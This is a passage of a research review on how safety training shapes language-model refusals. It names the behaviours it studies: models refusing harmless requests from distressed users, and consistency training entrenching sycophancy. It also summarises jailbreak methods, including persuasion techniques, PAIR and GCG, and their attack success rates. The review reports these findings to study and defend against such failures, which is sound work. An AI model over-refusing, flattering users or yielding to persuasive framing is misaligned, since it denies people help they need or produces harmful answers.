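Consistency training can also entrench a model's existing faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, ACT raised the rate of sycophantic answers by an average of 18.8 points and BCT by 10.0, though the BCT result was not statistically significant. Irpan and colleagues had found that both methods reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to their starting models, which had already learned to be sycophantic, so even their answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic. In a related comparison on Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in base models and had almost no effect in chat models.

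Most developers would start from a chat model, so the increase in sycophancy may not affect them. Copying the plain answer is still a problem for tone, because some plain answers are bad. Llama-3.1-8B failed to answer almost a fifth of Miao and colleagues' harmless requests even without added distress. A model trained to copy those responses would learn to leave the same requests unanswered when users are distressed. Removing bad plain answers before training would avoid this.

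Africa and Mani also tested their models on a standard set of harmful requests. After consistency training, the average harmful-compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Other kinds of fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, so consistency may not be the cause. But a developer who used the method only to reduce over-refusal would need to check that the model still refused harmful requests.

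### Keeping the decision and changing the answer

The hint experiments concern factual questions, where accepting a correct hint improves the answer. But no tone makes it right to help with a clearly harmful request, so a model loses nothing by ignoring tone when deciding whether to refuse one. Using context can even be dangerous. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that harmless personal details can lead a model to treat an inherently harmful request as legitimate.

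A model that ignores emotional cues would also lose little accuracy on ordinary factual questions. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put emotional sentences, including fearful ones, before standard test questions. Accuracy barely changed in mathematics and medicine, though it varied more on questions about social situations. But the tests scored only the chosen answer, so they couldn't detect a missing warning.

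The loss would fall mainly on requests like the one about location sharing. There, the model should help in either tone, but the answer should differ. If $D(y)=1$ when answer $y$ helps and 0 when it refuses, the developer needs only

$$\Pr_\theta\big[D(y)=1\mid s(x)\big]=\Pr_\theta\big[D(y)=1\mid x\big]$$

which is weaker than the full invariance that BCT and ACT aim for. A developer could instead sample several answers to the frightened message, discard any that refuse or only console, and train on those that give the settings with a suitable warning. None of these studies tested such a method.

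Even this weaker rule has exceptions. A model should usually answer a question about the maximum dose of a medicine directly, but if the message sounds suicidal, the model may need to withhold the figure and ask whether the person is safe. Most of the child-safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) wanted chatbots to ask about a young person's circumstances before answering. Asking first lets the model respond to a worrying tone without treating it as proof of danger.

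## Teaching models to recognise manipulative framing

Instead of ignoring a user's tone, a model can learn to notice when someone is using it to apply pressure. Suppose a user writes, "You're far cleverer than the other assistants, so I know you won't let me down. How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" A model that recognises manipulative framing would respond in four steps:

1. Name the framing, which here is flattery.
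2. Restate the core request, which is how to get red wine out of wool.
3. Judge whether that request is harmful.
4. Answer or refuse.

With $m$ for the message, the steps are

$$f=\mathrm{name}(m),\qquad c=\mathrm{restate}(m,f),\qquad d=\mathrm{judge}(c),\qquad y=\mathrm{respond}(m,d)$$

The judgement $d$ depends only on the restated request $c$, so flattery cannot get a harmful request answered or a harmless one refused. Naming the framing still helps, because the model can remove it more easily once it has identified it. The last step returns to the full message, which may contain details that the answer needs. If $d$ also depended on $f$, the model would be treating the framing as evidence of bad intent, which is risky because many honest people sound desperate.

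A developer can add these steps to an existing model through prompts or a second model that edits the input, or can train the model itself to perform them.

### Warnings and summaries

Zeng, Lin and colleagues tested early versions of the first approach in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024). They listed 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including appeals to authority, compliments, emotional appeals and threats. They then attacked five models with 50 harmful requests, trying every technique in up to ten rounds (up to 400 prompts per request). At least one prompt worked for over 90% of requests on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the attack had little success against the two Claude models.

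They compared three defences on the three vulnerable models without changing the models' weights. The first was a system prompt telling the model that it is "not easily persuaded" and knows right from wrong. The second used GPT-4 to reduce each message to its core request before the target model saw it. The third did the same with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on pairs of persuasive prompts and the plain requests behind them. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on each model and GPT-4's score out of 10 on MT-Bench, the test of conversational ability.

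| Defence | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| GPT-4 summariser | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Fine-tuned summariser | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

The fine-tuned summariser stopped nearly every attack but lowered the MT-Bench score by more than two points, probably because a summary discards instructions and details that an ordinary answer needs. The warning barely lowered the score, but attacks on GPT-4 still succeeded for 38% of requests. Paraphrasing the prompts left GPT-4's ASR at 60%, which suggests that a defence has to remove the appeal, not just reword it. Panda and Rai's neutral-language rewrite works on a similar principle.

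The defences also worked against attacks that weren't built around persuasion. On GPT-4, the ASR of the automated attack PAIR fell from 54% to 14% with the warning and 6% with the fine-tuned summariser. On GPT-3.5, the ASR of GCG's optimised strings fell from 86% to 0% with the warning and 8% with the summariser. Zeng and colleagues suggest that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion. A simpler explanation is that a summariser removes anything that isn't part of the request, including gibberish, and that a warning makes a model more cautious in general.

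If the warning does make models more cautious, it may also increase over-refusal, but the researchers did not measure this. They also did not test the defences against an attacker who knew about them. They recommended the warning for GPT-3.5 partly because it barely affected MT-Bench scores, although they had measured that effect on GPT-4.

They also found that the most effective techniques differed between subjects, which supports judging the request and not the framing. On GPT-3.5, for instance, negative emotional appeals worked better for political campaigning than for unauthorised legal advice. They concluded that blocking particular techniques would not be enough.

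### Giving a detector a list of techniques

The first step, naming the framing, is difficult even for a strong model. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sorted jailbreak techniques into seven families, one of which is persuasion. They divided persuasion into six categories:

- logic and evidence
- authority and social norms
- emotion, reciprocity and commitment
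- repeating an instruction
- urgency and scarcity
- manipulation and coercion.

Researchers had 48 students attack a small Italian–English model, mostly in Italian, and labelled the 1,364 resulting conversations by technique. The attacks succeeded in 14.4% of the 250 conversations that used persuasion, compared with 6.4% of those that used no technique.

They then asked GPT-5 to read the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks and decide whether the user was attempting one. It recognised 65.9% without the list of techniques and 78.0% with the list in its prompt. The list led it to catch 13 attempts it had missed and to miss 2 it had caught. If the list made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the gain is probably real for this set.

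However, all 91 conversations were jailbreaks. A detector that called every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%, and the list may simply have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that missed attacks matter more than false alarms, which only block harmless prompts. That is a poor assumption for a defence against tone-based jailbreaks, because many of the people it would wrongly block are upset and need help.

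GPT-5 was much worse at naming techniques than at noticing that something was wrong. In a second test, it found an average of only 22% of the technique families in the human labels, or 26% when given the list. For the narrower categories, the list raised the rate from 14% to 20%. These figures cover all seven families, so its accuracy on persuasion alone could differ. A defence that relied on correctly naming the manipulation would often fail.

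### Training the steps into the model

In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) compared prompting a model to identify the user's intent with training it to do so. For training, they had a larger model write the intent behind each of 100 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, followed by a safe reply. They added five times as many harmless instructions in the same format, or ten times as many for GPT-4.1 mini. The target model learned to state the intent before every answer.

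Each cell in the table gives the ASR of PAIR, then that of an attack combining a handwritten template with an optimised ending.

| Model | No defence | Prompted to find intent | Trained to find intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% / 90% | 32% / 17% | 19% / 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% / 99% | 89% / 92% | 22% / 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% / 63% | 60% / 48% | 40% / 0% |

Prompting helped Llama a good deal but Qwen hardly at all, presumably because it relies on an ability that a model may not have. Training lowered the attack success rate more than prompting did in all six comparisons. It also reduced school mathematics scores less on the two open models. Llama, for example, lost 2.2 points with training and 6.0 with prompting.

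Prompting increased refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts, while training reduced them below the undefended level on Llama and GPT-4.1 mini. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the statement of intent in the training data, which describes what the user wants without calling it safe or harmful, so a wrong label can't cause the model to refuse. In one example, a student asked how to "smash" an exam. The trained model treated this as a question about doing well, while models with other defences refused or treated it as a question about cheating. However, the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss sympathetic replies that don't answer the question.

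The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from stating the intent. The trained model had seen 100 disguised attacks, while the prompted model had seen none, and the standard safety fine-tuning used for comparison included only undisguised requests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from ordinary adversarial training. A fairer control would train a model on the same 100 attacks with plain refusals.

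In *ARMOR*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the first step. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose a strategy from a list in its system prompt, work out the core intent, check that intent against a safety policy, and then respond. The list drew on the techniques of Zeng and colleagues and of WildTeaming. During training, they randomly left out irrelevant strategies so that the model would learn to consult the list instead of memorising it.

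| Model | Harmful answers, PAIR prompts | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 78.4% |
| Original with list and policy in its prompt | 8.4% | 43.4% |
| Trained on all the steps | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Trained without naming the strategy | 13.1% | 5.2% |

Training without the naming step removed most of the benefit on PAIR prompts, so naming the strategy seems to help the model find the underlying request. When the fully trained model identified the intent correctly, it gave no unsafe answers. Zhao and colleagues also added the list and policy to the prompt of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, but its rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak only fell from 26.3% to 25.0%.

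The training data also included WildJailbreak prompts, so the 0.3% doesn't measure performance on held-out styles. A better test used four kinds of attack missing from the list, such as disguising a request as a coding task. The trained model gave harmful answers to at most 1% of these, and to none once the researchers added the new strategies to the list. Updating the list requires no retraining, which helps when attackers invent a new framing. Unlike tone-based jailbreaks, however, these attacks hide the request.

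The training lowered scores on two mathematics tests by about three points each, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 96.8% to 86.0%. The training data may explain some of that fall. Zhao and colleagues kept a disguised prompt only if its underlying intent was unsafe, and labelled every harmless prompt "no strategy used", so a named strategy always accompanied a harmful request. The model writes all its steps in one continuous answer, so the strategy it names can influence its judgement of the request. As in the WildJailbreak experiments, the model could then learn to refuse the style itself. Training examples that name the flattery or emotional appeal in a harmless request, and still answer the request, would break that association.

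### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

A model can also produce reasoning that appears to assess a request when its refusal is already determined. Kim and Kumar (2026) call such reasoning a "rubber stamp" in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. They gave four open reasoning models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the models rarely explored an unsafe line of thought. When the models did, their answers tended to become unsafe too.

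They wanted a model that could think through the harmful reading of a request and still give a safe answer. Their method, SEAR, uses reinforcement learning with two rewards on harmful prompts. Let $z$ be the reasoning, $y$ the final answer, and $M$ the scores between 0 and 1 that a moderation tool gives to a text for each category of harm. The rewards are

$$r_{\mathrm{reason}}(z)=\min\big(\max M(z),\;0.3\big),\qquad r_{\mathrm{answer}}(y)=1-\max M(y)$$

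The first reward rises as the reasoning becomes more harmful, up to a cap of 0.3. The second rises as the answer becomes safer. Suppose one attempt has reasoning that scores 0.6 for harm and an answer that scores 0.05, while another refuses immediately, with harm scores of 0.02 and 0.01. The first attempt receives rewards of 0.3 and 0.95, and the second receives 0.02 and 0.99. Training therefore favours the first attempt's reasoning and the second attempt's answer. On harmless prompts, the reward depends only on how helpful the answer is.

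Kim and Kumar first tried adding the two rewards together and crediting the total to the whole response. The answers quickly became safe, and training then kept making the reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made those answers less helpful. When they dropped attempts whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful, which defeated the purpose. Training became stable once they applied each reward only to its own part of the response.

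They tested safety with PAIR and GCG attacks on HarmBench requests, and over-refusal with three sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. They combined the share of attacks resisted ($a$) and the share of harmless prompts answered ($b$) into a single score, $\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}$.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.930 |
| Same training, rewards added together | 0.910 |
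| Same training, answer reward only | 0.892 |
| TARS-7B | 0.909 |

TARS, an earlier method, also trains models to reason about safety but rewards only the final answer. SEAR beat the version of TARS with over four times as many parameters, though by only 0.021. The two models also differ in more than their rewards; for example, SEAR's final weights are an average over four training runs. The second and third rows are fairer comparisons because those models used the same data, starting model and averaging. They suggest that separating the rewards brought a modest improvement.

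The combined score does not show the trade-off between safety and answering harmless prompts. A score of 0.930 could mean 93% on both measures, or perfect safety with only 85% of harmless prompts answered. The formula also gives uneven results a slightly higher score than even ones with the same average, since 100% and 80% give 0.906 while 90% on both gives 0.900.

SEAR also gave safer answers than the other models when Kim and Kumar replaced the start of each model's reasoning with harmful text. On one set of harmful requests, its average safety score was 0.901, compared with 0.894 for the model trained on the sum of the rewards, 0.869 for the one trained on the answer reward alone and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B. The same moderation tool supplied these scores and the training rewards, which may have inflated the scores of all three trained models. SEAR had the best average of the three on five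 general tests, but that comparison doesn't show how much safety training reduced the general ability of all three.

The method can reveal harmful content if a developer shows users the model's reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the model goes through the steps of a blackmail plan in its reasoning before it refuses.

SEAR's training teaches the third step, judging the request, without naming any framing. None of the tests varied emotional tone. The training also rewards the model for exploring the most harmful reading, and Kim and Kumar acknowledge that this may not be the best kind of exploration. When a user is frightened, the model needs to consider the innocent reading just as carefully.

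### A distressed person with a legitimate request

Suppose someone writes, "I'm shaking. My dad has taken his blood pressure tablets twice by mistake and I need to know what to do right now, please." The message isn't manipulative, but it fits two of Giarrusso and colleagues' persuasion categories, emotion and urgency. In capitals, it would also fit a third technique on their list, using upper-case text to simulate authority. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, classed emotional appeals as an ethical form of persuasion.

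A model can still handle the message well if it follows the steps strictly. The core request, what to do after a double dose, is harmless, so the model should answer. It should answer the original message rather than the summary, because "right now" affects what the person should do first. A summariser could easily remove that phrase before the message reaches the model.

None of the defences above has been tested this way, but Miao and colleagues show how models without them can fail. Their distressed and calm prompts both begin with a sentence about the user's feelings, so the extra refusals they found come from the distress, not from the added sentence. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B explained how to write a story involving deception when the user sounded calm, but refused and suggested a mental health professional when the user sounded distressed. Other replies acknowledged the user's feelings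 but ignored the question.

A clinician interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, warned that users given only a crisis number could feel the AI was "hanging up on them". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that abrupt refusals can harm people in severe distress.

Prompting a model to avoid over-refusal does not reliably work. When Miao and colleagues tried an existing prompt of this kind, the share of distressed but harmless requests that got no real answer fell from 21.4% to 15.1% on Llama but rose from 22.9% to 41.2% on Qwen3-8B. A developer who adds a warning about emotional manipulation should test it on each model, because its effect will probably vary too.

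Their own method estimates how distress shifts the internal features most closely tied to refusal, then subtracts that shift while the model processes the message, leaving the prompt and weights unchanged. Subtracting the shift once barely helped, so they subtracted 20 times the shift on Llama and 10 times on Qwen. The share of messages that got no real answer then fell to 7.3% on both models, while harmful answers stayed at zero on Llama and rose from 0.5% to 2.1% on Qwen. Llama had failed to answer 18.2% of the calm versions, so the method must do more than cancel the effect of distress. It seems to make the model less inclined to refuse in general. It also made some answers colder. On Qwen, 18 of the 61 answers that had acknowledged the user's feelings no longer did.

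To train the four steps for this case, a developer would need examples in which the model can answer the first step with "distressed, with no sign of manipulation". Some of these examples should be harmful requests, since an attacker can sound just as sincere, and the model should refuse them because of what they ask for. The target answer to a harmless request should address the question first and keep any sympathy brief.

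## Over-refusal: how it arises and how it has been reduced

Over-refusal can arise from the harmless parts of harmful training examples. A request for help with a fake customer testimonial, for instance, contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". If the training answer is a refusal, the model may become more likely to refuse people who simply want help with a video. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these cues refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

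### Removing the harm and keeping the rest

To extract the triggers, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request and change as little else as possible. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o answered it. One example is a request for a legal and secure way to get documents out of an office filing cabinet.

GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels. The first kept every action and object, the second could drop one of them, and the third could drop several. By the third level, the question no longer mentioned the filing cabinet and was only about safely obtaining documents from an office.

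They trained two models to refuse the original harmful requests, giving refusals 20% of the weight in the loss and harmless examples 80%. The Llama 3 model was an "uncensored" version that rarely refused anything before this training. The table shows how often each model refused the harmless versions.

| Harmless version | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
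| Trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Same content, new words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One element may go | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Several may go | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

New wording alone made almost no difference, so the models were reacting to what the request described and not to particular words. Refusals fell as the content moved further from the harmful original. On Llama 2, part of that fall predates the training, because the model already refused the closer versions more often. Training still raised the refusal rate more for the triggers (45 points) than for the loosest rewordings (29 points).

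The experiment can't show which part of a request causes over-refusal, because each trigger keeps nearly all of the request except the harm. The topic, the requested action and the plea for help therefore stay together.

### Harmless examples that match the triggers

To reduce over-refusal, Xue and colleagues paired the triggers with helpful answers and used these 248 examples as the harmless part of the training data, in place of about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The results for the Llama 3 model are below.

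| Measure | Before training | Ordinary instructions | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, general requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused, school mathematics | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused, OR-Bench hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| ASR, SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| ASR, JBB-Behaviors | 80.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

The matched examples removed much of the over-refusal but raised attack success by between two and seven points. Over-refusal did not fall below its level before training, although the paper's text says it did. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, the matched examples raised attack success more. They cut refusals on the OR-Bench subset from 98.5% to 57.1%, but increased the ASR on SORRY-Bench, a broad collection of harmful requests, from 8.2% to 25.3%.

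Refusing 96% of school mathematics problems is a severe failure that most safety training doesn't cause. Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples, for instance, didn't lower the model's score on general instructions. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much a developer with a sensible mix of training data would gain. All these rates also come from searching answers for refusal phrases, which could have missed unhelpful answers that contain none.

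The matching has to be close. With harmless examples built from the second level of rewording, the model refused 54.6% of the general requests, almost as many as with Alpaca, and the ASR on SORRY-Bench fell to 3.5%.

### Fear as a possible trigger

Suppose a developer collects harmful requests that open with "I'm terrified, please help me" and trains the model to refuse them. Removing the harmful content from these requests leaves the fear and the plea. If the harmless training data is calm, fear could become a refusal trigger, as the filing cabinet did. This is a hypothesis, since Xue and colleagues didn't vary tone.

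Training a model to refuse harmful requests written in a frightened tone could plausibly make it refuse harmless requests in that tone too. In the WildJailbreak experiments, styles that appeared only in harmful training prompts caused heavy over-refusal. Miao and colleagues provide weaker support. In the activations of both their models, adding distress moved harmless requests towards refusal, by 0.16 and 0.21 standard deviations, and hardly moved harmful ones. But nobody had deliberately trained these models on frightened attackers, and the experiment doesn't show where the association came from. The models may have learned from ordinary safety data to answer any sign of distress by recommending a counsellor.

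To test whether fearful wording in the harmful training examples causes over-refusal, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same harmful requests, worded fearfully for one and calmly for the other, and compare how often each refuses fearful but harmless requests. If the fearful wording does cause over-refusal, the result with looser rewordings suggests which harmless examples to add to the training set. Frightened questions about medicines, locks or strangers that the model should answer would be more useful than one about a wine stain, which may be too different from the harmful examples to help.

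### Refusing without saying so

The wording of the refusals matters too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each training refusal into a statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason that follows it. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the format of the answers to the harmful requests. In the table for Llama-3.1-8B, the first two columns give the share of harmful prompts the model answered, and the last two give the share of harmless look-alikes it answered. OKTest is a set of look-alikes similar to XSTest.

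| Format of the training refusals | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Statement within the reason | 3% | 3% | 58% | 52% |
| Reason, then statement | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| One of 15 statements, then reason | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
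| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Reason only, naming the request | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Dropping the statement and keeping only the reason raised the share of XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 71%. Reasons that named the requested action raised it further, presumably because they tie the refusal to something specific. For Mistral-7B, the share rose from 49% to 75% with the reason alone and to 83% with a specific reason. Harmful answers also became slightly more common. On MaliciousInstruct, Mistral's rate rose from zero to 6% with the reason alone and to 8% with a specific reason.

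The thank-you in the table contains no refusal, yet adding it to the reasons brought back 27 of the 32 points of over-refusal on XSTest. Most of the over-refusal therefore seems to come from a fixed opening that appears only on answers to harmful prompts, whatever the opening says. A model can learn to produce those few words at the first hint of danger, before its answer depends on what the user asked. Using 15 different statements, some formal and some sympathetic, recovered about half of the loss on XSTest and most of it on OKTest.

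In another experiment, Kim and Kim trained five models, each with a different chosen word, such as "shoot" or "money". They added the refusal statement only to training answers where the request contained that word, and left the other answers as reasons alone. Each model then answered 6 to 17 percentage points fewer of the harmless questions containing its own word than the other four models did on average. There were only 50 questions per word, so the smaller differences amount to three or four questions, but all five were in the same direction. A model trained to give a stock refusal only to fearful requests might likewise learn to associate refusal with fear.

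Removing the statement didn't make the models easier to jailbreak. Across four sets of requests, some of them jailbreaks, Llama's average rate of harmful compliance was 20% with reasons alone and 21% with the statement as well. Mistral's rates were 15% and 16%. Removing the statement changed average scores on six general benchmarks by less than a point.

This result is of limited use to developers for two reasons. First, refusals made up a fifth of the fine-tuning data, and after the past-tense experiments, heavy over-refusal at that share is unsurprising. Second, stock apologies have largely disappeared from newer commercial models. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in over 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 in 0–4%. Removing apologies is therefore unlikely to produce a 32-point gain in the newer models, though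 they may have other fixed openings.

A reason without a refusal also tends to read like a lecture on why the request is illegal or dangerous. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* warns that moral criticism may further distress someone who is already upset, so the reasons would need gentler wording than those in Kim and Kim's examples.

### Separating harmful prompts from their look-alikes

Lu and colleagues explain over-refusal by how training on one prompt changes the answer to another. If $z(x)$ is the list of scores a model gives to each possible first token after prompt $x$, they measure how strongly two prompts are linked by

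$$K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

Each gradient describes how a small change in the parameters would change the scores. When $K$ is large, an update that makes the model refuse $x$ also makes it more likely to refuse $x'$. $K$ was high between harmful prompts and their look-alikes, and safety training didn't reduce it. The effect also reached ordinary prompts. Partway through training, a small Qwen model had about a 10% probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form.

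Contrastive refinement reduces over-refusal by adding a stage before safety training. This stage uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones, and trains the model's earlier layers to represent the two groups differently. Refusal training then proceeds as usual. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, which the extra stage hadn't used, the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 34% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 85% for Llama-3-8B. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell by one and two percentage points, respectively. Adding the same harmless prompts to the fine-tuning data instead, with helpful answers, raised the share answered to 53% for Qwen and left it at 59% for Llama.

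The method did more harm to the quality of ordinary answers. A judge model rated the refined models' answers better than the unrefined models' about 46% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Llama's scores also fell by six points on one question-answering test and five on another, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved on both safety and answer quality.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, work on the updates themselves. They found that the updates from different harmful prompts resemble one another and mostly lie along a few directions. Their method, GOAL, takes the top ten of these as the columns of $V$ and removes them from the update $g$ for each harmless look-alike:

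$$\tilde g = g - VV^{\top}g$$

For example, if the only refusal direction lies along the first axis, an update of $(3,4)$ would become $(0,4)$. The model then learns to answer the look-alike prompt without directly changing its refusal directions. GOAL leaves the updates from harmful prompts unchanged and also adds a contrastive term like the one Lu and colleagues use.

The table shows the share of harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset that three older chat models answered. The three retrained versions of each model learned from harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, including some from OR-Bench but none of the test prompts.

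| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Contrastive refinement | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 62.3% | 58.1% | 63.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.5% | 66.0% | 73.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20.0% | 59.0% | 61.9% | 73.0% |

On the two Llama models, most of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples, 100 of which were harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. GOAL then added 11 points on one model and 14 on the other. A developer who hasn't yet collected such examples should collect them before trying GOAL.

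GOAL reduced ability only slightly, by at most 0.7 points on any of four general tests. Its effect on safety varied by model. On one set of harmful prompts, unsafe answers rose from 0.2% to 1.4% for Llama-2-7B, stayed at 0.2% for Llama-2-13B and fell from 2.5% to 1.2% for Gemma. The method also makes training more complicated because it requires a separate gradient for every example.

Neither study used emotional prompts. A developer who adapted these methods to tone would need fearful, flattering and calm prompts in both the harmful group and the look-alike group. If all the harmful prompts were fearful and all the look-alikes calm, the contrastive stage could meet its objective by separating fear from calm.

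Miao and colleagues tested some existing remedies on distressed users, but only ones that intervene while a model is running. One of them, Self-CD, lowers the probability of refusal words as the model writes. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the share of distressed but harmless requests that got no real answer from 21.4% to 4.7%, but raised the share of harmful requests answered from zero to 31.8%. Removing a single internal direction associated with false refusals was safer but less effective, leaving 13.5% of the harmless requests without a real answer and 1.0% of the harmful ones answered. Remedies designed for calm prompts can evidently help distressed users, but one that merely suppresses refusal also helps attackers.

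### Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

Many researchers expect a safer model to refuse more harmless requests. The best-known evidence comes from Cui and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal across 32 models. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) also reports a strong link between the two, across 24 models and with newly generated prompts.

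*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal on OR-Bench and harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer. A tradeoff between safety and over-refusal should have produced a negative correlation. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, although an appendix lists one model, Mistral-7B, at 0.04%.

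Models that refuse more prompts aren't necessarily safer. Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, had the highest over-refusal rate but still answered 11.7% of the harmful prompts.

The near-zero correlation is less solid than these examples because it depends heavily on Airavata. Without Airavata, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.4. Ranking all 21 models, which is closer to Cui and colleagues' method, gives about −0.3. Both results suggest the expected trade-off, though with so few models either could be chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) illustrates the risk of small samples with tests of AI agents, in which a correlation of −0.64 among seven models became +0.02 among 18.

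Measurement error also makes the results harder to interpret. Scores from the audit's two judge models correlated at 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance, and noise of that kind hides real relationships. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless prompts may be harmful, so a model that refuses 0.3% of them isn't necessarily better than one that refuses 1.5%.

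Even a reliable correlation of zero wouldn't mean that a developer can make a given model safer for free. Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses above a threshold $t$. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score $d$, both with a standard deviation of 1. With $\Phi$ for the normal distribution function,

$$\text{over-refusal}=1-\Phi(t),\qquad \text{harmful compliance}=\Phi(t-d)$$

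Take four invented models, two that distinguish harmful requests poorly ($d=2$) and two that distinguish them well ($d=4$).

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, cautious ($t=0.5$) | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Poor, lenient ($t=1.5$) | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Good, cautious ($t=1.5$) | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Good, lenient ($t=2.5$) | 0.6% | 6.7% |

The correlation between the two rates across the four models is only −0.15, even though moving the threshold within each model always improves one rate and worsens the other. The correlation is weak because the models also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so one model can do better than another on both rates.

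Training can change a model's threshold for refusing, its ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, or both. Lu and colleagues saw refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless look-alikes rise together during ordinary safety training, which suggests that mostly the threshold moved. The more refusal-heavy training mixes in the past-tense experiments seem to have had the same effect. Matched harmless examples and contrastive refinement seem to improve the ability to distinguish, and competing rewards may also improve it, but less. The audit shows that some models can do well on both harmful and harmless prompts, but developers still have to test on both kinds of prompt before and after changing their own models.

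### A million emotional messages

How much over-refusal is worth accepting depends on what share of messages are harmful. Suppose a chatbot receives a million emotional messages, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. A new defence cuts harmful compliance from 15% to 1%, so the chatbot gives 10 harmful answers instead of 150. If the defence also adds one percentage point of over-refusal across the 999,000 harmless messages, the chatbot refuses 9,990 more of them.

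Let $H$ be the average damage from a harmful answer and $C$ the average damage from a wrongful refusal. The defence is worth having if

$$\frac{H}{C}>\frac{9{,}990}{140}\approx 71$$

Writing a rude poem or a clumsy phishing email may not be 71 times as bad as refusing someone who needed help. Giving practical help with a weapon that could kill many people is far more than 71 times as bad, and preventing even one such answer could justify the refusals. An average over all harmful requests hides this difference. The developer could accept more over-refusal on the few subjects where the worst outcome is catastrophic and much less elsewhere, whatever the user's tone.

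The over-refusal rates from experiments can't be used directly in this calculation, because they usually cover only look-alikes, the harmless messages that resemble harmful ones. If 2% of harmless messages are look-alikes, a rise of one percentage point in over-refusal on them turns away about 200 people, and the ratio falls from 71 to 1.4. A rise of 18 points, like the one on look-alikes after BCT on Gemini, would turn away about 3,600. A developer therefore needs to know how common look-alikes are among real emotional messages, which none of the benchmarks measures.

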